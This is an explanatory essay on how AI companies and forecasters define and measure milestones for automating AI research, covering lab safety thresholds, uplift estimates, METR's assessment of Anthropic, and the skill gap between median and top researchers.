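Anthropic announced on November 10, 2026 that it had met the new threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's filings for its stock market listing. In a November 2 filing, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it had said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to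 have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

These statements are compatible, because the policy allows the company to act on progress it expects and the system card concerned a single model. But the question is now very different from the one Anthropic asked its staff in February. A company can expect progress to double without having an opinion about whether any existing model could do a junior researcher's job. METR's separate assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 also measured the pace of improvement.

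### OpenAI's engineer and intern

OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's policy is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement when its effect on the company is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

This is closer to an *addition test*, which considers what would happen if the company hired thousands of people at once. It isn't a rank test, because nobody compares the AI with an engineer directly, or a removal test, because nobody leaves. An AI could pass without being able to do an engineer's whole job, as long as it helped enough in other ways. For instance, it might fail at week-long projects but answer every researcher's questions in seconds.

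No lab has ever hired an engineer for each of its researchers, so the effect of doing so has to be guessed. Suppose implementation takes half of a researcher's time. An assistant who took over all of it would make the researcher at most twice as fast, and less than that if the assistant needed supervision. Anthropic employees reported a median uplift of 2x from Opus 4.6, while the company maintained that the model could not replace a junior researcher. If these estimates were right, and similar ones held at OpenAI, matching a mid-career engineer as an assistant might be easier than replacing an entry-level researcher.

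OpenAI's automated research intern was a goal, not a safety threshold. OpenAI set a deadline of September 2026 and said that month that it had met the goal. It now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI defines the intern as carrying out well-defined research tasks under human direction. This is close to the weaker standard that Anthropic had warned against confusing with entry-level work. So OpenAI's announcement doesn't imply that its agents could have passed Anthropic's old threshold, even though an intern sounds only slightly more junior than a new hire.

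In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

An agent that fails at more than half of its half-day assignments might still match an intern, since interns need help too. Comparing them would require knowing how often interns finish the same assignments alone. People also try agents on harder work as the agents improve, so a doubling of the success rate since March could understate the improvement. But researchers may also have learned which tasks are worth delegating, which would raise the rate even if the agents had stayed the same. Even correcting for both effects would not show whether an agent could keep a project going for the months that an internship lasts.

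### The median researcher

A median researcher at a leading AI company is much more experienced than a new hire. Kokotajlo and Lifland define their automated median researcher by skill at the cognitive work of research, or roughly the value of a person's labor. Their definition leaves out how scarce compute limits what anyone can achieve.

That choice helps an AI that is much better at coding than at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect very strong coding to make up for below-average research taste. Suppose a median researcher needs five days for each experiment, with three spent writing the code and two spent planning it and interpreting the result. An AI that codes almost instantly but still needs the other two days can do two and a half experiments in five days. If each of its experiments is at least 40% as informative as the researcher's, the AI learns at least as much as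 the researcher in that time.

It also uses two and a half times as much compute, a serious drawback when chips are scarce. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a reason to think fast coding would still help. Companies currently run several projects at once, partly so that one team's experiments can use the chips while another team writes code. If coding took almost no time, a company would have less need to fill the gaps with weaker projects and could devote more compute to its best ones. But someone has to identify the best projects, and an AI with below-average taste is probably not well suited to that. In their main scenario elite human scientists do it, which suggests that the AI matches a median researcher most convincingly when better researchers direct its work.

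Running more experiments can make up for choosing less informative ones, but not easily for misreading the results. If an AI draws the wrong lesson from an experiment and chooses the next three on that basis, working faster takes it further in the wrong direction. Anthropic's staff described a weakness of this kind when they complained that Opus 4.6 struggled to revise its plans in light of new information.

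The two AI 2027 papers differ on how good the first superhuman coder's research taste will be. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it below the median, while two of the forecasters in the *Timelines Forecast* expect it to be at the 50th percentile or higher. If those two forecasters are right, the first superhuman coder would be at least a median researcher in every respect. If its taste is below the median, whether it counts as a median researcher depends on how much its coding skill makes up for that. Since Lifland worked on both papers, the disagreement probably reflects how rough these guesses are rather than a dispute between two camps.

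The position of the median matters most for the milestones far beyond it. A superintelligent AI researcher must be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median. If the best human is worth four median researchers, the AI must be worth 16 (four squared) of the best. If the company then hires many less experienced people and the median falls by half while the best researcher stays the same, the best is worth eight median researchers. The AI must then be worth 64 of the best, four times as many as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that humans alone would take 19 years to get from the best researcher's level to the superintelligent level, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years, so uncertainty about the median is only one of several problems.

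### Is a new hire a coherent standard?

"The work of an entry-level researcher" is ambiguous because a new hire's work in the first week is very different from their work a year later. Companies rarely hire junior researchers just for what they can do in their first month. A new hire takes up other people's time, makes mistakes that a colleague has to find, and gradually becomes able to run a project.

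On their first day, new hires have many of the same weaknesses that Anthropic's staff found in Opus 4.6, such as not understanding the organization's priorities or knowing a large codebase. But they learn these things within weeks, and are expected to. In effect, the entry-level threshold tested whether an AI could acquire and keep that knowledge. A benchmark of separate tasks, each a few hours long, cannot measure this because the model starts each task with no memory of the last one unless the evaluators supply it.

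The three months in Anthropic's question roughly substituted for onboarding, except that the company would adapt its tools to the model instead of a new hire adapting to the company. This is a reasonable way to be fair to an AI, but it makes the standard depend on how much work the engineers do. Some of Anthropic's respondents thought the model's missing context and tools would take significant effort to fix, so the answer could change with the size of the team assigned to the work.

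One defense of using a new hire as the standard is that AI systems also improve. A company that uses AI in place of a junior researcher gets a better model every few months, which improves all the copies at once. A lesson that one copy writes down can be available to every other copy the same day, whereas each human recruit has to learn it separately. So copies that each learn less than a person from a mistake might still improve faster as a group. But a new model usually comes with better general skills and no more information about the company's current projects, which a junior researcher learns about by working there.

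Fixing a period can make the standard precise. An evaluator could compare an AI with several recruits over the same first six months, counting the supervision each needed and letting them all keep what they learned. That would test the job Anthropic described, including coherence over several weeks. However, the company would probably have replaced the model by the time the test ended.

If AI skills stay as uneven as they are now, AI might meet even a precise entry-level standard only after reaching milestones that sound harder, such as the superhuman coder. A superhuman coder has to match the best engineer only at coding, but an AI that fully automates an entry-level researcher's work has to match a much less skilled person at everything that person does, including asking for clarification at the right moment and noticing that a result looks wrong. In one run, Opus 4.6 did kernel optimization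 that Anthropic estimated would take an expert more than 40 hours, but its users thought it couldn't be trusted with an ordinary week of work.

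## What does replacing a whole research workforce require?

An AI can match a whole staff even if each copy is an unreliable worker, because the company can check a copy's output, run the job again or use another copy. But extra copies can't make up for a kind of work that none of them can do. The difficulty of a workforce milestone depends mostly on how badly such gaps hold up the rest of the work.

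### Two statements of the Automated Coder

AI Futures has defined the Automated Coder (AC) in two ways. Under the December 2025 definition, AIs using 5% of a company's compute must get as much coding done as its human coders would without AI. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) instead consider an AI company to have reached AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

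Both definitions compare a company that has AIs and no coders with one that has coders and no AIs, and the milestone is the point where the two are equally productive. Real companies have both AIs and coders, so neither company in the comparison resembles a real one.

The layoff version is probably a little easier to satisfy, because it puts no limit on the AIs' compute and applies to whichever company reaches the milestone. By then, that company's engineers may have spent years directing agents in a codebase the agents mostly wrote, in which case losing AI would hurt the company more than never having had it.

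Either version requires less than matching the company's best engineer, because the AIs replace its actual coders, most of whom are much less skilled. An AI that codes like an average engineer could qualify if the company ran enough copies and had an efficient way to pick out the good attempts. Lifland considers the superhuman coder similar to AC but somewhat stronger.

AC is still a broad standard because the AIs have to cover every job the company's coding requires, and a coding staff usually includes someone who can do each one.

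AI Futures now describes its superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in similar terms. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone also compares AI with a whole workforce, but one better than any company employs.

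### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, considers AI research fully automated if firing the leading AI company's entire technical staff would slow its technical progress, measured on relevant benchmarks, by less than 25%. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary" and says other numbers would make the milestone more or less extreme.

Cotra's test compares the AIs with the company as it was the day before the firing, when people and AIs were working together. This is a much higher bar than AC, which compares the AIs with people who have no AI.

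Cotra also defines three points on the way to a sector that doesn't need people:

- *Adequacy* is when machines can first produce anything at all without people, however slowly.
- *Parity* is when removing the machines would first slow the sector more than removing the people would.
- *Supremacy* is when removing the people would first raise output.

Farming hasn't reached adequacy. Cotra thinks that removing the machines would cut yields by well over 90%, while removing the farmers would cut them by 100% because the machines would stand idle. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is there. So the huge contribution of tractors to farming is no evidence that tractors could farm without people.

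AI has reached supremacy in chess. A person working with a chess program can still draw against another program by accepting every move their own program suggests, but the person adds nothing. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use programs without people.

AC is parity applied to coding alone. Cotra's 25% test is beyond parity, but only somewhat, in her view. She doubts that AI research has reached even adequacy. She expects that if AI agents replaced all the people, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wouldn't be totally shocked if AI research had already reached adequacy, since tens of thousands of agents writing mostly terrible code might still move the field forward a little over several years. Nobody is likely to find out, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

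### Why uplift at parity is large

Suppose a company has 100 coders who spend 90% of their time on routine work and 10% on difficult work, such as finding out why a huge training run is failing. Every project needs both kinds of work in the same proportion. Suppose also that AI can do the routine work almost instantly and at almost no cost, but is much weaker at the difficult work.

Without AI, the company's coders do ten people's worth of difficult work at any time. The AIs alone reach parity, matching the company's normal pace, once they can do as much difficult work as ten coders. But if the company also keeps its coders, all 100 can move to the difficult work. The AIs add the equivalent of ten more, so the company moves eleven times as fast as it did without AI.

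| Difficult work the AIs can do, in coders | Pace of AIs alone | Pace of coders and AIs together | Loss if the coders leave | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% | Not yet adequate |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 99% | Past adequacy |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 91% | Parity |
| 300 | 30 | 40 | 25% | Cotra's 25% test |

The coders' pace without AI is 1, so the third column is also the uplift. In this example, uplift at parity is 1 + 1/d, where d is the difficult share of the work. It would be 21 if d were 5% and about 34 if d were 3%.

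Kokotajlo's median estimate of coding uplift at AC is 20, and the full model from his group, AI Futures, gives 32 in the median case. In the simple example, these correspond to difficult shares of about 5% and 3%. The full model spreads tasks over a range of difficulty instead of sorting them into two kinds. The group thinks 32 is probably a little high, because the model doesn't account for AIs completing some coding tasks by less efficient methods than people use.

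The uplift figure is large only because of the bottleneck. If AIs and people were equally good at every kind of work, then at parity the AIs would double the workforce and uplift would be 2, or less if the extra workers made each other less productive. So anyone who expects AC at an uplift of 20 must think AI will remain poor at some coding tasks long after it has become very good at the rest.

The table also shows a weakness of uplift as a measure of how close AI is to replacing people. Uplift rises only from 10 to 11 while the AIs go from being helpless alone to matching the whole staff. In reality, better AI would also shrink the difficult share, which would raise uplift much more. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* ranks uplift among the most relevant measures of how close full automation is. AI Futures now gives it the most weight in forecasting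 AC, because it is more confident about the uplift AC implies than about the time horizon AC implies. Both uses depend on the difficult share shrinking steadily. If a small share stayed difficult, uplift could be very high at a company that still couldn't run for a month without its staff.

The bottleneck also affects how far Cotra's 25% test is beyond parity. In the example, the AIs' capacity for difficult work has to grow 30-fold to get from parity to the test. Without a bottleneck, it would have to grow only threefold, which better fits Cotra's description of her test as somewhat beyond parity.

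### How strict are the bottlenecks?

The example assumes that extra routine work is useless unless the amount of difficult work also increases. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, used Anthropic's code output to test a similar assumption about research as a whole. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that code was useless without a matching amount of thinking, writing and discussion. Even if coding took no time, they could only double the other work, so they would have use for only twice as much code, and an eightfold rise would be impossible.

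Kwa therefore considered a range of formulas in which extra code has diminishing returns. The simplest, known as Cobb-Douglas, gives an uplift of 8 raised to the power of coding's share of the time. With a share of one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The uplift barely changes if coding and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, researchers have moved time from coding to other work, so AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times as much code. A smaller speedup explains the same output if they are easy to substitute, because researchers have put more time into coding.

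The estimate depends more on what the extra code is worth. AI may write longer code for the same result, and researchers now write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing one experiment. Kwa calculated that if AI's code were 1.83 times as long, and AI helped less with the most important code, uplift would be about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's best guess was about 2.5.

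These results suggest that the bottleneck between coding and the rest of research is less severe than the one in the example. They provide less evidence about bottlenecks within coding, which matter for AC. Kwa assumed, but did not measure, that important and unimportant code are hard to substitute for each other.

Research progress also depends on compute, so losing people reduces progress by less than it reduces research labor. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress rises with research labor to the power 0.55. If the 100 people in the example were the whole research staff, firing them at parity would cut research labor by 91% but progress by only 73%. To pass the 25% test, the AIs would then need to do as much difficult work as about 150 people, instead of 300.

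### Would a company at parity lay anyone off?

A reader of the AI Futures Project newsletter objected that layoffs are a terrible measure, partly because of labor laws. Companies can't always dismiss people when they stop needing them, and they dismiss people for many reasons unrelated to AI. The reader proposed watching when a company's spending on AI reaches a certain fraction of its payroll. Another reader complained that no company faces the choice in the AC definition. Giving up either its engineers or its AI would probably ruin a company, so even imagining both outcomes wouldn't settle a dispute about whether it had reached AC. Kokotajlo acknowledged the weaknesses and asked for a better idea, saying the alternatives the group had considered all seemed worse.

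The objection is right about real layoffs, and the worked example gives a stronger reason than labor law. At parity, a company that laid off its coders would lose 91% of its output, so it would keep them and probably want more. Mass layoffs because of AI would be a sign that a company was far beyond AC, so their absence is no evidence that it hasn't reached AC. The definition still works, because it is meaningful to ask which of two ruinous outcomes would be worse even if nobody can run the experiment.

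Spending on AI has the advantage of appearing in a company's accounts. By October, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, more than most software engineers earn. But a company decides how much to spend on AI while it still has people to direct it. A farm can spend more on machinery than on wages and still harvest nothing if everyone leaves. In the example, a company would pay a lot for AIs that made its coders ten times as fast, even if the AIs could do nothing without them. Spending also depends on prices, so it could fall as AI gets cheaper, even if the AI also gets better.

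OpenAI's survey of its own researchers may be a better substitute. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep its coding agents. This is the layoff question with a percentage as the answer, and AC would correspond roughly to 100% for coders. The answers are hypothetical, but a company could repeat the survey every quarter and track the change.

### Any team at Google

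The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a threshold at AI that could fully replace "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost. This reference group falls between the individual researcher and the whole staff.

The word "any" probably means every team, so the AI would have to be able to replace whichever one Google chose. If it meant "at least one", the threshold would be far lower, because a model might qualify by replacing a single team whose results a computer can check, such as one that makes code run faster on chips. The framework doesn't define the word, but the security it recommends suggests the stricter reading. The recommendation is level 4 on a scale from the think tank RAND, because someone with access to such an AI and enough compute might quickly build much more powerful systems.

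On the stricter reading, Google's threshold is in one way harder to reach than parity. An AI that could do the work of only 19 teams out of 20 would not meet it, even though the company might still make faster progress with that AI than its old staff did without AI, if it could manage without the last team's work. In another way the threshold is easier to reach, because an AI that replaces one team still has people around it who maintain the infrastructure, decide what the team should work on and notice when its results look wrong. An AI that could replace each team individually might therefore be unable to replace all of them at once.

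Google's cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's, which covers AI that could substitute for Anthropic's research staff at up to five times the cost. A company in a race might pay double for AI that worked much faster than its researchers, but Google's wording might not cover that AI.

Google also has a lower threshold with no reference human. A model crosses it if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Google says it may judge both thresholds partly by how much AI is speeding up its own research, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into automating AI research than Google does.

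### How close is Anthropic to replacing its staff?

No lab has tested whether it could do without its researchers, but METR has examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on interviews and on internal data that outsiders rarely see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

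METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

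Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that unreleased models rule this out. METR also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said that Anthropic's mid-July models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

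Doubling the pace of AI progress takes an uplift of more than 2, because researchers' work is only one driver of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the uplift by splitting growth in AI capabilities into two sources, bigger training runs and better methods. If capabilities normally grow ninefold a year, with each source contributing a factor of three, twice that pace means 81-fold growth. If training runs still grow only threefold, better methods have to supply the other 27-fold. That is three normal years' worth, so methods must improve about three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

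Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast to make methods improve two to three times as fast. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the pace takes more and more help. Cotra roughly estimates that this requires an uplift of about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic employees have informally reported. At that uplift, each researcher would effectively have ten days for every day in the outside world, which Cotra thinks no amount of hiring could have achieved.

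Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling progress requires an uplift of only about 3.5. Much of the difference from Cotra's estimate is because Cotra allows separately for training compute and for ideas getting harder to find.

An uplift of 10 would also be surprising because coding is only part of a researcher's work. If it was half, the other half would have to go at least five times faster, however fast the coding became, unless extra code could replace thought. According to Kwa, Anthropic said in April that its acceleration was mostly in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Either that changed a great deal in six months, researchers now get by with much less of the other work, or the uplift is well below 10.

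Even an uplift of 10 wouldn't show that Anthropic was near parity. In the worked example, coders reach that uplift with AIs that can't do any of the difficult work. METR's report is more direct evidence of what AI can do alone. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Together these findings suggest that Anthropic's staff work much faster with AI, but that AI could not yet replace them.

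## How far above the median is the best AI researcher?

A milestone that uses the best researcher as its reference human is harder to reach the further that researcher is ahead of everyone else. The *median-to-top gap* measures this lead by how many times more valuable the best researcher's work or choices are than the median researcher's.

The gap between the median and the best researcher may be most of what now separates AI from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues examined the runs of their forecasting model that matched METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic. In the median case, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September.

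Nobody has measured the gap between the best and the median AI researcher. Forecasters rely on the opinions of about twenty people, supplemented by research on other professions and by what labs pay their top researchers.

### A survey of eight friends

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked, roughly, how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Their own guess beforehand was 4 times. The median answer was 6.25 times, and the median for choosing experiments, the part that depends on research taste, was 3.25 times.

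Dividing 6.25 by 3.25 gives about 1.9 for engineering, though medians of separate answers don't have to multiply exactly. By these numbers, researchers differ more in taste than in coding, so matching the best person requires a larger improvement over the median in taste.

Eight friends are a weak sample, and friends of people who forecast very fast AI progress may share some of their views. The respondents also had to compare two hypothetical companies. Someone at a lab has probably seen what its best researcher can do, but has never seen a thousand people that good competing for the same chips. Respondents may have thought of one brilliant colleague and answered an easier question about that person instead.

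The survey also measured the speed of research, not the value of a person's labor. Under Greenblatt's formula for how research labor drives progress, a company would need 28 times as much labor to progress 6.25 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that measuring labor directly would give roughly the same result, but by Greenblatt's formula the gap in labor is more than four times the gap in speed.

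Real companies employ a mixture of people, so making everyone as good as the best would help them less than it would help a company of median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a real company would gain a factor of 2.5, the square root of 6.25. Whether that is right depends on how individual skill adds up to a lab's output. The two figures are easy to confuse. Tom Davidson, who models AI progress at the research group Forethought, used the survey to estimate how much faster research would go if AI had ten times as much effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). Davidson first got 1.5 times, but a reader pointed out that the calculation needed 6.25 instead of 2.5. The corrected result was 2.2 times, while Davidson's own model implied 4.

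### From 3.7 to 4, and a survey of twelve

AI Futures no longer takes its estimate directly from the eight answers. In its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. That percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The group assumes that taste is lognormal, so each standard deviation multiplies it by about 1.53.

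Lifland raised the figure to 4 in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo was already using 4, and Halstead chose 4.35. Lifland's change followed early results from a test of AI research taste that Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) published in October as *TasteVal*. In the test, a person or a model designs experiments and a fixed AI coder carries them out. A person or model that reaches a given score with half as much compute as another counts as having twice the taste.

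*TasteVal* is better evidence about AI than about the gap between human researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, about three per task, and used the best attempt on each task as the human standard. Three people are far too few to show how taste varies across a lab, but the same setup could measure the gap if enough researchers took part. Each expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary and computing, so having 100 researchers attempt one task would cost about $900,000. A company that pays some researchers tens of millions of dollars a year could easily afford that.

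AI Futures bases its lognormal distribution of taste on a survey with 12 responses. The group compared how much taste rises per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with how much it rises per standard deviation between the median and the top. Under a lognormal distribution the two rates are equal, so their ratio is 1. The median ratio in the survey was 1.01 if respondents were thinking of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they were thinking of 100.

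That is some support for a lognormal distribution. If taste followed a bell curve, each further standard deviation would add the same amount, and so a shrinking percentage, which would put the ratio below 1. The figure for a group of 100 is slightly below 1, but twelve opinions are too few to tell whether the difference is meaningful. The survey also covers only existing researchers.

A gap of 3.7 makes researchers less unequal than some talk about star researchers suggests. With a factor of 1.53 per standard deviation, the top tenth of researchers have about 20% of the total taste, and the top hundredth have less than 3%. This is a mild tail, although Kokotajlo and Lifland described the distribution of taste as apparently heavy-tailed.

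### The best of how many?

A larger lab's best researcher tends to be further ahead of the median, and for a bell curve statisticians can calculate how far ahead the best of a given number of people will be on average. Applying the AI Futures estimates to those distances gives the typical best researcher at labs of different sizes:

| Researchers at the lab | Best person's average distance above the median | Taste relative to the median, if the 99.9th percentile is 3.7 | The same, if the 99.9th percentile is 4 |
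|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 5.6 |

In the 3.7 column, an AI with 3.3 times the median researcher's taste would rank above the best person at a typical lab of 100 and below the best person at a typical lab of 1,000. If the larger lab tripled its staff without lowering its hiring standards, the taste of its best researcher would typically rise from 3.9 to about 4.5 times the median.

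Chance also affects how far the best researcher is above the median. If many labs each recruited 1,000 people in the same way from the same pool, then in about two-thirds of the labs the best researcher would have between 3.4 and 4.5 times the median person's taste.

Group size could also explain why the two estimates of taste differ. The best of about 230 researchers would typically have 3.25 times the median taste under the 3.7 assumption. The eight respondents may have been thinking of the people they knew instead of the whole company. If so, their answer and the later figure describe the same distribution.

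Lab size probably matters less for the superhuman coder (SC), whose reference human is the best engineer. If the best of 1,000 engineers is 1.9 times as good as the median, the best of 100 is about 1.7 times as good. AI Futures mostly avoids this dependence on lab size by tying its estimate to the 99.9th percentile. But its definitions also use phrases like "the top researcher", and how good that person is depends on the size of the company.

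### Unequal performance in other fields

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) found that a power law fit job performance better than a bell curve in 94% of 198 samples, which covered 633,263 academics, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Psychologists who study work had long assumed a bell curve.

Power laws have much heavier tails than the distribution AI Futures uses. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that the number of scientists who publish n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². If this held exactly, about 60% of authors would have published only one paper, and the most prolific author in a group of 1,000 would have about ten times as many papers as the most prolific in a group of 100. In the table above, going from 100 to 1,000 researchers raises the best person's taste by only about a third.

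Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the result depends on how performance is measured. If a study counts rare successes, such as award nominations or articles in leading journals, most people will have none or one and a few will have many, even when their underlying skill differs much less. Measures that cover everyone in a job and record how they do it produce something closer to a bell curve.

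Aguinis also moved away from the power law. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017) compared several curves on 229 samples of individual output, and in about three-quarters of them the curve that fit best had an exponential tail. That kind of tail falls off faster than a power law and, far enough out, faster than a lognormal distribution. If AI research resembled most of these occupations, AI Futures would be overestimating the taste of people far above today's best.

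There is still a good reason to expect researchers' output to be roughly lognormal. In 1957 William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, examined publications and patents at research laboratories and found a roughly lognormal spread. He explained this by proposing that publishing a paper requires several abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognizing a worthwhile result and writing it up, and that these multiply. Someone 50% better than a colleague in each of eight such abilities would publish about 26 times as much. Skill in choosing an experiment, designing it and interpreting the result plausibly multiplies too, since a well-chosen experiment is worth little to someone who misreads the outcome.

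Citation counts can show that influence in science is very unequal, partly because of differences between scientists. In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of their papers, which suggests that luck plays a large part. They also found that each scientist has a fairly stable personal factor that raises or lowers the citations of all their work.

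Citation counts don't measure how much slower a field would have moved without a particular person, because a rival might have published the same result a month later. Famous scientists also attract citations, students and computing power partly because they are famous. A paper with thirty authors adds to the citation counts of all thirty.

Citation studies also cover a whole field, including people no leading lab would hire. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. Combined with their estimate that the best company researcher has 3.25 times the taste of the company median, that would put the best company researcher at about 10 to 33 times the worldwide median. The spread among published scientists could therefore be very wide even if the spread inside a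 lab is fairly narrow.

### Large pay gaps and small skill gaps

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite salaries and conversations with people at the labs as evidence of a large gap. Star researchers at leading labs earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues and perhaps over a hundred times as much as the average postdoc, according to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026). But the article argues that pay gaps this large could arise even if the stars were only slightly better.

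The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. In the 2012 Olympic 100 meters, for example, Usain Bolt finished 0.12 seconds ahead of the silver medalist, whom most people can't name. The effect requires that one person's work can reach many customers and that quantity can't easily replace quality. Epoch AI thinks AI research meets both conditions. A handful of models serve almost a billion ChatGPT users, so a small improvement is worth a lot, and labs have too few chips to try every researcher's ideas.

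Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring a second very good researcher adds little, because that person finds the same two insights. If the third insight is worth $30 million to the lab, and very good researchers are common enough to hire for $1 million each, the lab would pay up to $31 million for the star. The star would then earn up to 31 times as much for being 1.5 times as skilled.

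Pay reflects other things too. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and many manage teams. Labs that believe they are in a race for an enormous prize may pay a great deal for a slight advantage. Epoch AI also acknowledges that labs may misjudge how much researcher quality matters.

The skill gap could still be large. The article argues that pay is compatible with a 1.5-fold or a 10-fold gap, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. Epoch AI concludes that simulating a top researcher might speed up research by much less than a hundredfold pay gap suggests, but doubts that people who expect an intelligence explosion rely heavily on the pay gap. Indeed, Kokotajlo and Lifland rely mostly on their survey, and even its larger figure, 6.25, is well below the ratio of salaries.

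### Being the only one at the top

The best researcher may also benefit from finding ideas that others would miss. A reader suggested to Davidson that an AI more intelligent than everyone before it would find many ideas that were easy for it but almost impossible for them. Davidson thought the very best humans should already have a smaller version of this advantage, because nobody else is finding the ideas that are easy for them. Davidson guessed that the survey's predicted speedup might have been about as large if it had compared the best person with the tenth best rather than the median.

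This guess conflicts with the lognormal model. Under the 3.7 assumption, the best researcher in a lab of 1,000 typically has 3.9 times the taste of the median researcher but less than 1.5 times the taste of the tenth best. If Davidson is right, either taste rises much more steeply at the top than AI Futures assumes, or a person's results depend on rivals as well as on taste.

The two explanations have different consequences for AI. Suppose the best researcher at a lab sees twenty good ideas that nobody else there does and works through them in two years. Twenty equally good colleagues would finish the same ideas in about five weeks and then have to look for harder ones, so their spectacular first month would be a poor guide to later years. One star's record can therefore exaggerate what a company full of such stars, or AI copies of them, would keep achieving. The survey of eight asked about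 a whole company, so careful respondents should have allowed for this, but those thinking of one impressive colleague may not have.

An AI that surpassed every human would be the first to choose among the ideas beyond human reach. Davidson takes this as a reason to think that gains in intelligence might be worth more above the human range than within it.

### The gap as a unit of measurement

Forecasters also use the median-to-top gap to describe AIs better than any human. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) must be two such gaps above the company's best researcher. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends this standard to virtually all cognitive tasks, with the median professional in place of the median researcher. AI Futures also estimates how many median-to-top gaps separate top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) from a SAR.

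Since two gaps multiply to the square of one, small disagreements about human researchers become large disagreements about superintelligence:

| Median-to-top gap | SIAR compared with the best human | SIAR compared with the median researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 8 times |
| 3.25 (survey of eight, taste only) | 11 times | 34 times |
| 3.7 (AI Futures, 2025) | 14 times | 51 times |
| 4 (Lifland, August 2026) | 16 times | 64 times |
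| 6.25 (survey of eight, all skills) | 39 times | 244 times |

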